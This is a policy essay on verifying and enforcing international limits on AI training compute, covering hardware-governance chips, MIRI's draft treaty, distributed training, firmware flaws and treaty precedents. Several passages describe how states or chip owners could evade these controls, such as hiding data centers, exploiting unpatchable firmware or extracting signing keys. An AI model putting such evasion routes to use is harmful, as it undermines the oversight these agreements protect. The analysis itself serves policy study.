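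Receipts also cover only the chips that produce them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well states could find hidden data centers. Satellite images usually reveal a site with the computing power of about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. A site a tenth that size uses the same kind of cooling as hospitals and hotels, and one with about 100 chips fits in a 12-meter container. If a state actively hides its work, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

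Sites of that size could seriously damage an agreement. At a third of peak 8-bit speed, 100,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 17 days, and 10,000 could finish it in about six months. The smaller site would take roughly as long as the trailing state in Gan's example needs after a two-year pause.

Aarne and Petrie point out that enforced rules have an advantage if a state hides chips that it has reported lost. A chip that only verifies can do anything its new operators want, as long as they never have it produce a receipt. A chip with enforced rules would keep blocking prohibited work unless someone broke its protections. The parties could also disable missing chips by refusing to renew their licenses, but that requires the power over chips that a wary state wants to keep out of the agreement.

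### When the law compels the proof

A government can also require owners by law to report, and Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that sharing information could be voluntary or compelled. They argue that devices built only for verification would give states no coercive power they did not already have. That is true insofar as a government can already fine a company or close its data center, but better evidence makes a reporting law more effective. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order imposed similar reporting requirements from 2023 until a new order revoked it in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that both relied on figures that companies reported themselves. With guarantee processors, a government could require a signed receipt instead.

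The demands could also grow. A government might ask for the size of each training run at first, its data sources a year later and the purpose of every large job the year after that. If the chip needed new software to produce the later proofs, the owner could decline to install it. But once most companies had complied, officials would probably treat a refusal as a sign of guilt. The government could then impose a restriction without changing the chip, by punishing owners who failed to prove they had obeyed it.

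How much protection remains depends on who applies the pressure. A state that imports chips can refuse a foreign government's demand for proof and keep using the chips it has, although it may not be able to buy more. A company has much less protection from its own government, which can order it to shut down a data center regardless of what its chips can enforce.

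## The case for keeping the power to tighten the rules

All of these promises make it harder to respond to a danger that nobody knew about at signing. People have mostly learned what AI systems can do by building them, so the parties will probably discover which restrictions they need after agreeing on the first ones. In the interim report of August 2024, Petrie and colleagues pointed out that two years earlier there had been no apparent need for an international AI safety summit or national AI safety institutes, though both existed by the time they wrote.

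For this reason, Aarne and Petrie consider a permissive ratchet unsuitable in many cases. They also note that it prevents the parties from adding new kinds of control. For example, if an agreement covered only model training, they could never extend it to the use of trained models.

In August 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, judged that running existing models did not obviously bring superintelligence much closer, so they focused on restricting training. Newer models do a growing share of AI companies' own research, so a promise made that year never to restrict finished models could already look much riskier.

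### The MIRI draft agreement

MIRI's November 2025 proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, keeps broad powers to tighten the rules. Its purpose is to halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and further training of existing models above 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, while smaller runs would need no permission. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a declared, monitored facility.

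The MIRI team describes these numbers as guesses. It would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so it limits the amount of computing instead. The team already thinks the cluster limit might have to fall from 16 chips to eight. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that 16 chips is twice the limit the book called clearly safe. A promise never to lower the limit below 16 chips would make one of these guesses permanent.

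The two texts share most of their restrictions but differ on who can change them:

| | MIRI draft | Book website's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Executive council | United States and China at first | 15 states, including the Security Council's five permanent members |
| Emergency change | Director-General acts at once, for 30 days | Same |
| Keeping the change after 30 days | Every council member must agree | A majority is enough if there is no consensus within 24 hours |
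| Amending the main text | Every council member must agree | Any party can block an amendment |
| Leaving | 12 months' notice and loss of large clusters | Same |

The emergency power avoids the delay of reaching unanimity, but only for thirty days. The MIRI draft doesn't specify whether the Director-General, who heads its technical body, could then issue the same restriction again. A single council member could not stop this by dismissing the Director-General, because dismissal also requires consensus.

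A thirty-day emergency limit would also be too short for some of the hardware in the flexHEG reports. If a chip's license lasts three months, the limit could expire before it takes effect on that chip. The MIRI draft relies mainly on inspectors and national laws, which could be used to enforce a limit sooner, but a version enforced by chips would need licenses much shorter than the emergency period.

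For slower changes, the technical body would test models trained within the limits and use the results to decide whether the limits should move. A review conference would meet every three years. States outside the council could attend and recommend amendments, but amendments would take effect only when the council agreed.

Normally, a state in that position could protect itself by leaving. The MIRI draft allows withdrawal if extraordinary events threaten a state's supreme interests, a standard phrase in arms control. But during the 12-month notice period, the state would have to hand over or permanently disable all its clusters above the limit, along with its equipment for making advanced chips. After withdrawing, it could still face sabotage or military attack if there were credible evidence that it was working toward superintelligence.

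The MIRI team acknowledges that these terms go beyond what it could readily find in past treaties. It defends them by pointing to North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. If a single violation could be fatal for everyone, an easy exit would defeat the agreement's purpose. But under these terms, most members would have no veto, no guaranteed minimum beyond the current thresholds and no way to leave with their data centers intact. Only the two council members would have a strong assurance against lasting new restrictions.

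### How quickly a fixed allowance erodes

Better algorithms make a fixed allowance of computing more powerful every year. Suppose a permanent floor allows clusters of 10¹⁷ operations per second, or about fifty H100s. A cluster running at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days would perform about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, less than a third of the amount at which MIRI's ban would begin.

If efficiency triples every year, then after about 13 months the same run will match a 10²⁴-operation run at the original efficiency. After five years, without any new chips, it will match a run of about 7.6 × 10²⁵ operations, or 76 times the ban's threshold.

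The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), and the MIRI draft also uses it. Later estimates vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found rates that were higher but broadly consistent with earlier work. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a rough analysis from December 2025 by Aaron Scher of the MIRI team, examines how quickly the compute needed to match earlier models' abilities falls. That is the relevant measure for a floor, although some of the gain may come from training on the output of stronger models, which a halt at the frontier would limit.

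*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect slower progress. It attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 to the adoption of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with scale. It concludes that small models progressed much more slowly than people had assumed. If this remains true, a small permitted cluster will gain less each year than a frontier developer. Threefold is therefore a reasonable central assumption, but a permanent promise would also have to work if progress were much faster.

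The power to tighten thresholds does not fully solve the problem of training becoming more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, keeping the same degree of control would mean lowering a 16-chip limit to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. The MIRI team concludes that any verification system that isn't draconian could last only a few years, because ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Its draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training methods.

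If the research restrictions worked, efficiency would improve slowly and a fixed allowance would stay harmless for much longer, which complicates the argument against a floor. A permanent floor is most dangerous when research continues freely, as it would under many less ambitious agreements. A sudden advance is harder to handle than steady progress. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone cut the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. The parties might get little warning of another such jump, which is a good argument for an emergency power.

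### Training across weakly connected clusters

The cluster-size rule also depends on slow connections to stop many small clusters from training one large model. In conventional training, chips exchange updates after every step, which requires very fast links. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method in which groups of chips train separately for many steps before combining their results. With eight groups, the method performed as well as conventional training with 500 times less communication, although the models were small.

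The method has since been used to train larger models. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. The training ran over the internet, and participants could join and leave freely. By a common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, the run used about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. That is almost half of MIRI's limit, but less than 0.5% of a 10²⁶-operation run.

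A bandwidth cap would have to be very low to prevent joint training over slow links. At two bytes per parameter, a full set of updates for a 72-billion-parameter model is 144 gigabytes. Sending one set a day requires an average of only 13 megabits per second, which many home connections are fast enough for, and compression reduces the requirement further. The MIRI draft treats chips in separate machines as one cluster if the links between them exceed 25 gigabits per second, which is fast enough to send the full set in less than a minute. It also counts any chips networked to work on the same job, so joint training over slower links would still be illegal, but inspectors would have to discover it because the slow links wouldn't prevent it.

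Small clusters are also limited by memory, because in the basic method each cluster needs enough for the whole model. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes, and conventional training takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, so they could train a model of at most about 80 billion parameters. Developers can divide a larger model among clusters, but then the clusters usually have to communicate more.

Aarne and Petrie doubted in 2025 that anyone would ever train models near the frontier across large numbers of home computers. The model in *Covenant-72B* was far from the frontier, so it does not refute this. Aarne and Petrie also expected flexHEG devices to be able to detect and block distributed training among themselves. But nobody could add such detection later to a permanent baseline ruleset, while an updateable one could cover each new method as it appeared. MIRI would go further and restrict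 research on distributed methods that could move the development of superintelligence outside monitored facilities.

### How defenders of a floor can respond

Defenders' argument that a floor permits only what people could do anyway with uncontrolled chips is persuasive only while such chips are plentiful, and a permanent floor would outlast that period. The MIRI team expects AI chips to last only a few years. It also thinks that adding controls to existing chips might take one to two years if governments were already tracking them.

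Aarne and Petrie reply more generally that better algorithms help large developers as well as small ones, so the developers with the most computing power should stay ahead and can use stronger AI to defend against weaker AI. They think governing the frontier as it advances will probably be enough, without holding every smaller developer below a fixed level of capability forever. On this view, the AI that a floor permits can become more powerful every year without becoming more dangerous relative to everything else.

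The MIRI team disagrees because it expects some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, to favor the attacker even when the defender has better AI. The agreement it proposes would also stop the frontier from advancing, so small clusters would gradually catch up with the defenders. Whether a floor is safe therefore depends largely on whether danger comes from a model's absolute abilities or from its advantage over other models. Aarne and Petrie's reply is reasonable for many cyberattacks, which defenders can counter by fixing flaws first, but it is much less reassuring for a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

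The parties could also set the floor conservatively, as Petrie and colleagues recommend. The difficulty is how much caution permanence requires. The table assumes that a run becomes dangerous at the equivalent of 10²⁶ operations today and that an owner uses one cluster at 40 percent of its speed for 90 days. It gives the largest cluster, in H100s, that would stay below that level for the whole period:

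| How long the floor must stay safe | Efficiency doubles yearly | Efficiency triples yearly | Efficiency rises tenfold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2,000 | 600 | 16 |
| 5 years | 500 | 67 | 0.2 |
| 10 years | 16 | 0.3 | Almost nothing |

A three-year floor could be generous under the central assumption, and a five-year floor could still be useful, but a ten-year floor would protect less than one chip. Longer runs or cooperation between clusters would lower all of these floors. A conservative floor is therefore plausible for a limited term, but a permanent one would have to either protect almost nothing or bet on progress slowing.

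One compromise would be to publish a schedule in advance. The floor might start at 600 chips and fall by two-thirds each year, reaching 67 after two years. When they bought their chips, owners would know the strictest rules they could later face. But the parties would still have to forecast progress correctly, because they could not tighten the schedule in response to a surprise.

The most practical objection is that states may refuse to join without some guarantee against added restrictions. Petrie and colleagues warn that whoever sets enforceable rules can, with very few resources, exert great power over how people use the devices. A state that stays out for this reason is not bound by any of the agreement's restrictions, so a weaker agreement that includes it could be safer than a stricter one that doesn't.

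The MIRI draft deals with reluctant states mainly through incentives and pressure. Members could keep using AI chips under supervision, while outsiders could not buy them and might face sanctions. This might work on a country that imports all its chips, but it would be much less likely to work on the United States or China. The draft gives each of them a veto, so even a proposal built around the power to tighten the rules offers a guarantee to the two states whose participation it most needs.

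### When a permanent promise protects a wrong

Promises that nobody can revise also raise a moral objection, because the parties may later realize they have protected something terrible. The framers of the US Constitution made such a promise in 1787, knowing what they were protecting. Article I barred Congress from prohibiting the importation of enslaved people before 1808, and Article V barred any amendment to that clause before then, so even an overwhelming majority could not lawfully end the protection early.

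The convention accepted the clause to secure agreement. Delegates from the Deep South warned that their states would not join a union that could stop the slave trade. A committee proposed protecting the trade until 1800, and the convention extended the protection to 1808. James Madison objected that twenty years would produce all the harm that anyone could fear from the freedom to import slaves.

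The expiry date allowed Congress to ban the import of enslaved people but did not require it to. Congress passed a ban in March 1807, and it took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed. Until then, states could ban imports themselves, and they did. But South Carolina reopened its trade at the end of 1803, and traders brought in roughly 40,000 people before the federal ban took effect. Owners of AI chips might similarly rush to use a permission that was about to end.

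The clause's expiry freed nobody already enslaved and left the slave trade within the United States intact. Smuggling also continued. The enslaved population grew from about 1.2 million in 1810 to nearly four million in 1860, and slavery remained legal in parts of the country until the Thirteenth Amendment abolished it in 1865.

The comparison with AI has limits. Several delegates denounced the slave trade at the convention, whereas the parties to an AI agreement would presumably guarantee only uses they thought harmless. But in both cases, the people who bear the harm may have no part in the bargain. Governments and chip owners might agree on a floor that suits them both, and the victims of a model trained under it could not ask anyone to change the rule.

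Restrictions that are hard to remove can also keep injustices in place. For example, a limit might keep poorer countries from developing medical AI long after experts had concluded that the technology was safe. Under the MIRI draft, which has no end date, either the United States or China could keep that limit in force even if every other member wanted to lift it.

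## Whether rules that cannot be changed can be made secure

Making a rule permanent can also make mistakes in it permanent. On a chip, the rule has to be code, and code has bugs. If the signers can force a repair onto every chip, they can use the same channel to force a restriction. If they can't, a flaw in the permanent part stays for as long as the chips run.

In the flexHEG reports, Petrie and colleagues write that bugs or loopholes in a baseline ruleset "could not reliably be fixed later", which is one reason they consider it hard to build. Petrie and Aarne call this a major downside of any permanent fallback. The most worrying example, in a footnote in Aarne and Petrie, is original firmware that does not block everything it was supposed to block.

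### Why a repair looks like a restriction

Repairing a loophole and adding a restriction both block jobs that the chip currently allows. The difference is that a new restriction blocks jobs the agreement promised to allow, while a repair blocks jobs it did not. The chip cannot check for this difference, because its only record of what the agreement promised is the code that contains the flaw.

Suppose the floor allows clusters of up to 100 chips, but a counting error lets 10,000 chips pass as 100. An update that fixed the error would make the chips reject clusters they accepted the day before, and so would an update that cut the limit from 100 chips to 10. Anyone who has read the agreement can see that the first update is a repair, but the chip cannot distinguish the two kinds of update.

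Some flaws don't cause this conflict, because the owner wants them fixed:

| Flaw | Who is harmed | Would the owner install a repair? |
|---|---|---|
| The chip allows jobs that the agreement forbids | The other parties | Not if the owner wants to run those jobs |
| The chip refuses jobs that the agreement promised to allow | The owner | Yes |
| An outsider can disable the chip or steal data from it | Mainly the owner | Yes, if the chip still works well enough |

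Only loopholes that benefit the owner need a forced repair. That narrows the problem, but these are also the loopholes that could defeat the agreement.

### How a state could veto a repair

Suppose State A finds a flaw that lets chips ignore the limit on training runs, and secretly uses it to remove the limit from its own chips. Months later, State B's engineers find the same flaw and propose a patch, which every approver must sign. State A can refuse to sign without revealing what it has done. It can claim that the patch might hide a new restriction and ask for a longer review, as an honest but cautious party might.

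What follows depends on what the devices do when the current firmware expires:

- If they lock, every state's chips stop except A's, as in the case that Aarne and Petrie describe.
- If they fall back on a baseline ruleset, the other states keep a reduced service while A carries on with frontier research.
- If a few approvers can extend the current firmware, everyone keeps running the flawed version. B can then exploit the flaw too, so A loses its advantage, but the limit no longer binds anybody.

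B would probably prefer the extension, even though it amounts to giving up the rule. If the flaw is in the baseline ruleset, no signature could repair it, so A has nothing to veto.

The harm also depends on how many chips the flaw affects. Aarne and Petrie note that breaking rules about AI development requires compromising many chips, whereas a few would be enough to break rules about how people use a finished model. Compromising a single device might let an attacker copy a powerful model out of the system. A repair that takes a month could still interrupt a long training run, but it could not undo the copying of a model.

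The parties could let a majority approve repairs. But as with other update classes, they would then need a way to stop the majority from labeling a restriction a repair.

### The same choice in blockchain programs

Blockchain programmers have for years had to choose whether the programs they publish can be changed later. A program on a blockchain such as Ethereum can hold funds, and nobody can change it after it is published unless its programmers included a way to do so. Users have to trust whoever controls the changes or, if no changes are possible, the code itself.

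The software company Parity Technologies offered digital wallets that all relied on the same piece of code. In November 2017 a user took ownership of that code and deleted it. According to Parity, as quoted by Sophos, this blocked 513,774 ether in 587 wallets, worth about $170 million at that week's price. Someone had recommended a step in August that would have prevented this, as Proskauer notes, but Parity had not taken it. Nobody stole the ether, but the wallets could not work without the deleted code, and their owners could not connect them to a new copy.

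A researcher told Fortune (2017) that only a "hard fork", a change to the rules of Ethereum itself, could reactivate the code. Ethereum's users had adopted one in 2016 to reverse a large theft. Parity proposed ways to revive deleted programs, but Hacking Distributed's *Parity Proposals' Potential Problems* (2017) warned that this would create new security problems. In 2018 a vote weighted by ether holdings went against one version of the plan, and the funds stayed frozen.

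The repair was therefore possible, but most of the people who had to agree to it had lost nothing, and some feared the precedent. An approver whose own chips still worked might be similarly reluctant to repair a fault that disabled a rival's chips.

Compound, a lending program, allowed changes, but only slowly. At the end of September 2021, an update mistakenly began paying some users far too many of the program's tokens, putting about 280,000 tokens, worth more than $80 million, at risk. Every change required about a week of review, voting and mandatory delay, and nobody could switch off the payments in the meantime. Before the fix took effect, someone triggered a routine transfer that moved roughly 200,000 more tokens into the faulty program.

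The mandatory delay was meant to protect users by giving them time to withdraw their money before a change they disliked took effect, but it also held up the repair. An update had introduced Compound's flaw in the first place. A permanent program cannot acquire new flaws through updates, which is a security advantage for a floor, provided that its first version is sound.

### Balancer and the end of the pause period

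The exchange Balancer tried a compromise in which a small group could halt trading only during the first three months after launch. After that, according to its documentation, *Emergency Pause*, the system "becomes unstoppable". Users could still withdraw money during a pause. Many of Balancer's trading pools, programs that each hold a set of tokens, had a similar period of six months.

In 2023 attackers stole from some of these pools after the pause period had ended. Balancer's *Payload PR*, a 2024 proposal to its members, argued that the power to pause all affected pools would have prevented any losses. It introduced a new version with a four-year pause period, which it called a "shift in thinking away from truly unstoppable pools", while the older pools remained unchanged.

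On 3 November 2025, attackers exploited a rounding error in both generations of pool. ForkLog reports that the older version, whose protective period had expired, suffered most of the damage, while an automatic system paused the newer version and spared it from heavy losses. This is good evidence that the power to intervene made a large difference, although the pools may have differed in other ways, such as how much money they held.

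AMBCrypto, citing Balancer's final account, puts the total stolen at $121.1 million and the amount that rescuers protected or recovered at $45.7 million. Two of the projects that had copied Balancer's code also lost $16.2 million between them, according to CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis*. BlockSec reports that once the method was public, other attackers repeated it within minutes. Every state that had chips with a permanent rule could likewise exploit a published flaw in that rule, although doing so might take more equipment.

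Since nobody could pause the older pools, the defenders had to remove the money before thieves did. Xeonus and 0xDanko, in *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, describe one such operation, which saved about $4.1 million. Judging by the block numbers they list, it happened about nine days after the first theft, so the money had been exposed to a known flaw all that time.

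The flaw was years old. According to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025), the firm had reported the rounding problem in 2021 in a different type of pool, but could not tell whether anyone could exploit it and marked its severity "undetermined". In 2022 the firm reviewed the type of pool that attackers later robbed, but the code containing the flaw was outside the scope of that review. A probation period of three or six months therefore ended long before anyone knew how serious the problem was.

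Blockchain programs are an imperfect comparison for chips. Money can leave a blockchain program in seconds, whereas even a very large secret data center would need weeks for a frontier training run, so parties to an AI agreement would often have longer to react. But they would also face attackers who had far greater resources and owned the hardware they were attacking.

### Flaws in permanent boot code

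Most modern chips already contain a small permanent program, called boot code, in memory that nobody can rewrite. A device runs this code first when it powers up, and the code checks the signature on whatever the device loads next. The boot code has to be permanent because an attacker who could replace it could remove the check. A permanent floor would need the same kind of storage for the same reason.

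Researchers have found serious flaws in such code. One, published in 2018, was in an Nvidia chip used in Nintendo's Switch console. Nintendo could make small corrections to the chip's boot code only before a console left the factory, so it could fix new consoles but not the millions it had already sold. In 2019 a researcher published a flaw in the boot code of the chips in iPhones from the 4S to the X. Apple could not remove it with a software update, but its later chips did not have it.

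A closer parallel to a flexHEG device came in 2020, when researchers found a flaw in the permanent code of a security component that Intel had built into most of its chips over the previous five years. They warned that an attacker might use the flaw to extract a secret key that helps a machine prove its identity. Intel issued updates that made the flaw harder to exploit but could not rewrite the permanent code. A flexHEG device also needs a secret key to sign claims about itself, and if the owner could extract that key, the device's receipts would be worthless.

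An attacker needed physical access to exploit the console and iPhone flaws. This requirement protects phones significantly, because owners usually keep them out of thieves' hands. In an AI agreement, the most likely attacker is the owner of the chips, who has thousands to practice on and no time limit.

Aarne and Petrie give some reasons why a purpose-built design could be more secure. Commercial chipmakers rush to release products and cut back on security testing, and buyers are poorly placed to judge how secure the chips are. An unhurried, open process with expert review would probably produce more secure chips. If the designers had to justify every choice to engineers from rival states, each side might also worry less that the other had planted a subtle weakness. That worry would be especially serious for a permanent layer, since nobody could remove the weakness after discovering it.

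### What a proof of correctness covers

Testing can miss a flaw that occurs only in rare circumstances. A mathematical proof can rule out such flaws by covering every possible input, and a computer can check each step. The best-known software proved this way is seL4, a kernel, the core part of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. Aarne and Petrie list it among the open projects that a flexHEG design might build on.

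In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a proof that the seL4 kernel's code matches its formal specification. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof had about 200,000 lines. The work took about 20 person-years, including the development of tools and methods, and exposed more than 140 bugs.

At that rate, proving 1,000 lines of code would take about 2.3 person-years. An alliance of governments could easily afford this for a floor that small, even without recent advances. The proof's assumptions are therefore a bigger obstacle to a secure floor than its cost.

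The original seL4 proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly, that the compiler translated the C code faithfully, and that the kernel's start-up code and about 600 lines written in a lower-level language were correct. Later work removed the compiler assumption for some processors. A floor would also need proofs of its start-up code, since that code would contain much of its permanent part. No proof about software can show that the enclosure will resist a drill or that a chip won't leak secrets through its power consumption. Aarne and Petrie consider the guarantee processor's software and logical design well suited to verification, but physical defenses much less so.

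A proof can also establish the wrong thing. In 2022, the security firm Certora used formal proofs on Balancer's pools. According to Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025), the firm proved that users' shares never added up to more than the total supply, and that nobody could create new shares without adding assets. The proofs were correct, but they did not cover whether a series of trades could exploit rounding to extract value.

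After the attack, Certora identified two statements that would have caught the problem. One was that a user who exchanges one token for another and then back should never end up with more than they started with. The idea is simple, but nobody had written it down as a property to prove. The drafters of a floor would face the same difficulty. They might prove that no cluster exceeds 100 chips, but not that a hundred such clusters cannot work together through a channel the drafters had overlooked.

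### How AI affects attack and defense

AI makes it cheaper to look for flaws. In August 2025 the US defense research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for automated systems. The systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organizers had planted in real software and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Models have since improved a great deal, and by late 2026 the strongest could find and exploit serious flaws with little human help.

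For ordinary software, this helps both sides, because defenders can use the same tools to find flaws and then send out repairs. The designers of permanent code can and should search it with the best models available before production, but they cannot fix flaws found later. An attacker in 2032 would use 2032 models against code that was checked with 2026 models. Since flexHEG designs are supposed to be open source, every state could keep searching them for flaws for as long as the chips were in use.

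Balancer illustrates this without AI. Trail of Bits recalls that in 2021 the industry did not regard rounding errors as a significant risk. Attackers became more sophisticated as easier targets disappeared, and by 2025 they were able to take more than $100 million using a rounding issue that experts had been unable to classify.

If a proof about code is correct and its assumptions hold, even a more capable attacker cannot make the code break the proven rule. AI is also making proofs much easier to produce. By late 2026, AI systems were writing long machine-checked proofs in research mathematics, and software verification uses similar methods. A small, separate program checks each proof, so people don't have to trust the AI that wrote it, but they still have to read the statement being proved and decide whether it is the right one.

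Governments could already afford to verify a small floor, so cheaper proofs would probably matter more for the rest of the system. They could cover the much larger body of updateable firmware and the chip's logical design. They could also make repairs faster, since a team could prove an emergency patch correct in days instead of months. Attackers would then concentrate on whatever the proofs assumed to be secure, such as the physical enclosure, the factory and the people who hold the signing keys.

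On balance, AI strengthens the case for proofs and weakens the case for permanent code that has only passed tests and reviews. AI does much less to prevent errors in the specification. It could suggest properties the drafters forgot, such as Certora's round-trip rule, but nobody can prove that the list of properties is complete.

### A very small verified floor

Designers can reduce the risk by making the permanent part as small as possible. Suppose, for illustration, that careful review leaves an average of one serious flaw in every 2,000 lines of code, scattered at random. A permanent layer of 1,000 lines would have about a 61 percent chance of containing no serious flaws, while one of 10,000 lines would have less than a 1 percent chance. A proof would greatly improve both figures, but the smaller program would still be easier to specify correctly.

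A smaller program can offer less, though. The simplest floor would let each chip work alone, with only a slow connection to other chips. The cluster-size rule is more useful, but each of its steps needs its own code. An owner who wants a meaningful floor has to accept more code that cannot be changed, and therefore more risk.

The chip would identify irrevocably allowed workloads by checking for an authority's signature, and the method of checking would itself be permanent. Petrie and Aarne recommend signatures that can withstand quantum computers, whose development AI might speed up. If someone broke the method anyway, they could sign any workload as safe, and the floor would allow it at any scale.

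A modest floor is therefore not automatically safe. Even if the agreement is meant to allow only small jobs, a bug could allow far larger ones. The danger depends on how much can go wrong in the code, so a small allowance helps only if it makes the code simpler.

### Repairs only for demonstrated bugs

The signers could keep the power to change the permanent layer but use it only after someone has demonstrated a flaw. L2BEAT, a research group that assesses networks built on top of Ethereum, applies such a standard. Many of these networks have an emergency council that can change the code. To reach L2BEAT's highest stage, a network must let its council act only on errors that the blockchain can detect, and give users at least 30 days to withdraw before any other change they may not want.

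L2BEAT's middle stage is less strict. *Constrained pause design +/- implementation* (kyzooghost, 2025) quotes its guiding principle that, bugs aside, blocking a withdrawal indefinitely should require compromising at least 75 percent of the council. In kyzooghost's own network, a malicious minority could have blocked withdrawals indefinitely by declaring an emergency pause with no time limit. kyzooghost proposed allowing only short pauses, with a waiting period between them.

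To copy the highest standard, an AI chip would need a way to detect a bug without trusting anyone's claim that one exists. Aarne and Petrie describe a design for another purpose that could help. Two rival blocs would each build a guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the two processors produced different outputs. A mismatch could instead unlock the repair channel, because it would prove that at least one processor is wrong.

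This would make it impossible to repair any flaw that both processors share. If the specification omitted something, as in Balancer's case, both would produce the same wrong answer. A state that found a flaw in only one processor could also keep it secret, and the chips would detect it only when that state exploited it, possibly on hidden devices.

The right to leave is also hard to reproduce. A user of a blockchain network can move their money elsewhere within 30 days, but a data-center owner can't take its chips out of their enclosures. The nearest equivalent would be for the owner to reject the change and fall back on the baseline ruleset. If the change is to the baseline itself, the owner doesn't have that option and can only use the 30 days to object.

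A chip could also require any forced patch to come with a proof that every job promised by the floor would still run. This would use "proof-carrying code", which the computer scientist George Necula described in 1997. A program arrives with a proof that it obeys a stated rule, and the receiving machine checks the proof before running it. Signers could then close loopholes without blocking any of the promised jobs. Rice's theorem would not prevent this, because the chip would only have to check a proof that somebody else had found.

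This idea has not been worked out into a design for AI chips. The written promise and the program that checks proofs would become the new permanent layer, with the same problem on a smaller scale. The promise would also have to cover speed, or a patch could satisfy it while making every job a thousand times slower. But "any job on fewer than 100 chips" is much easier to state formally than a ban on phoning home. Of the compromises here, this one comes closest to separating repairs from restrictions, and it becomes more practical as AI makes proofs easier to produce.

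### Emergency patches that expire

A small group could also have the power to act immediately for a limited time. Lido, a large Ethereum service, lets committees pause parts of its system for a fixed period because a vote of its members "can take many days", according to Lido's *CircuitBreaker*. The earlier version of this power could be used only once and expired after a year. Its replacement operates indefinitely, but each pause still has a time limit.

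That history is a warning to a wary party, because the power to impose temporary pauses became permanent. The details of a limit can also undo it. Balancer's newer pools restart automatically after a while if nobody extends a pause. Yet *Payload PR* mentions that an authorized person could end a pause and begin another in a single step, and so keep resetting the countdown until the four-year period ends. The proposal also warned that outsiders might coerce whoever held the power into stopping the exchange.

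An AI agreement could require a gap between emergency patches. If each patch lasted 30 days and the next could not begin until 60 days after it ended, signers could restrict chips this way for at most a third of the time. The gap would have to apply to all emergency patches, because otherwise signers could avoid it by alternating between two slightly different ones.

An expiring patch closes a loophole in the permanent layer only temporarily, so a state that wants to exploit the loophole can wait for the patch to expire. Expiring patches are therefore most useful for flaws in the updateable firmware, where they give the approvers time to agree on a permanent fix. Even there, an approver that benefits from the flaw can let the 30 days run out and then refuse to sign.

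### Voluntary patches

Under a permissive ratchet, owners usually decide whether to install repairs, so nobody can impose a restriction on them by disguising it as a patch. This works for flaws that harm owners, such as one that lets an outsider disable their chips, and most owners would probably install those repairs quickly.

If updates are voluntary, the parties can't be certain that loopholes will be closed. They could still ask for proof that an update was installed, but a state that intended to exploit the flaw could refuse or claim that some of its chips were missing. Petrie and Aarne consider voluntary updates insufficient for chips that are supposed to enforce rules, but sufficient for chips that only prove what they have done, because each proof identifies the rules the chip was following.

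### Replacement as chips age

A flaw that nobody can repair lasts until owners replace the hardware. Petrie and Aarne cite an analysis by Epoch AI suggesting that a generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. Until then, the parties would have to accept the flaw or monitor the affected chips by other means, such as inspections.

The estimate depends on rapid growth in the total computing power of Nvidia's chips, which was doubling every ten months, according to the same research group. If every new chip had the corrected code, the flawed chips' share would fall to a quarter after 20 months and a sixteenth after 40. But the manufacturer would first need time to correct the design. If that took a year and sales of the old design continued, the stock of flawed chips would more than double before their share began to fall.

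The number of flawed chips would not fall until owners scrapped them. A state with 100,000 flawed chips would still have all of them, enough for a large secret training run, when flawed chips made up only a sixteenth of the world's computing power. The parties could agree to destroy or exchange the flawed chips, but the state that most wanted to use the flaw would have the least reason to hand them over. Replacement would also be slowest under an agreement that limited the production of new chips, because owners would keep the old ones for longer.

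## How such promises have fared in treaties and laws

Governments have made such promises for decades without hardware to enforce them. Trade rules, arms control treaties and ordinary laws contain pledges not to add restrictions, dates on which restrictions end, and voting rules for adopting new ones. Five of these arrangements faced a serious test between 2018 and 2026. The outcome often depended less on how firmly the parties had promised than on what would happen by default if they later failed to agree.

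### The WTO's promise not to tax electronic transmissions

In May 1998 the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed to "continue their current practice of not imposing customs duties on electronic transmissions". The promise covered downloads such as films and software. Like a guarantee against new chip restrictions, it protected a freedom people already had.

Jose (2026) explains in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* that the promise was never permanent and that members had to renew it by consensus, usually at ministerial conferences held about every two years. It lapsed after the 1999 and 2003 conferences broke down over other matters, but members revived it both times. Few products were traded digitally in those years, so the promise cost governments little. As digital trade grew, several developing countries came to see it as a loss of tariff revenue and of freedom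 to set their own policies. Any member could block renewal, so governments also used renewal as leverage in wider negotiations.

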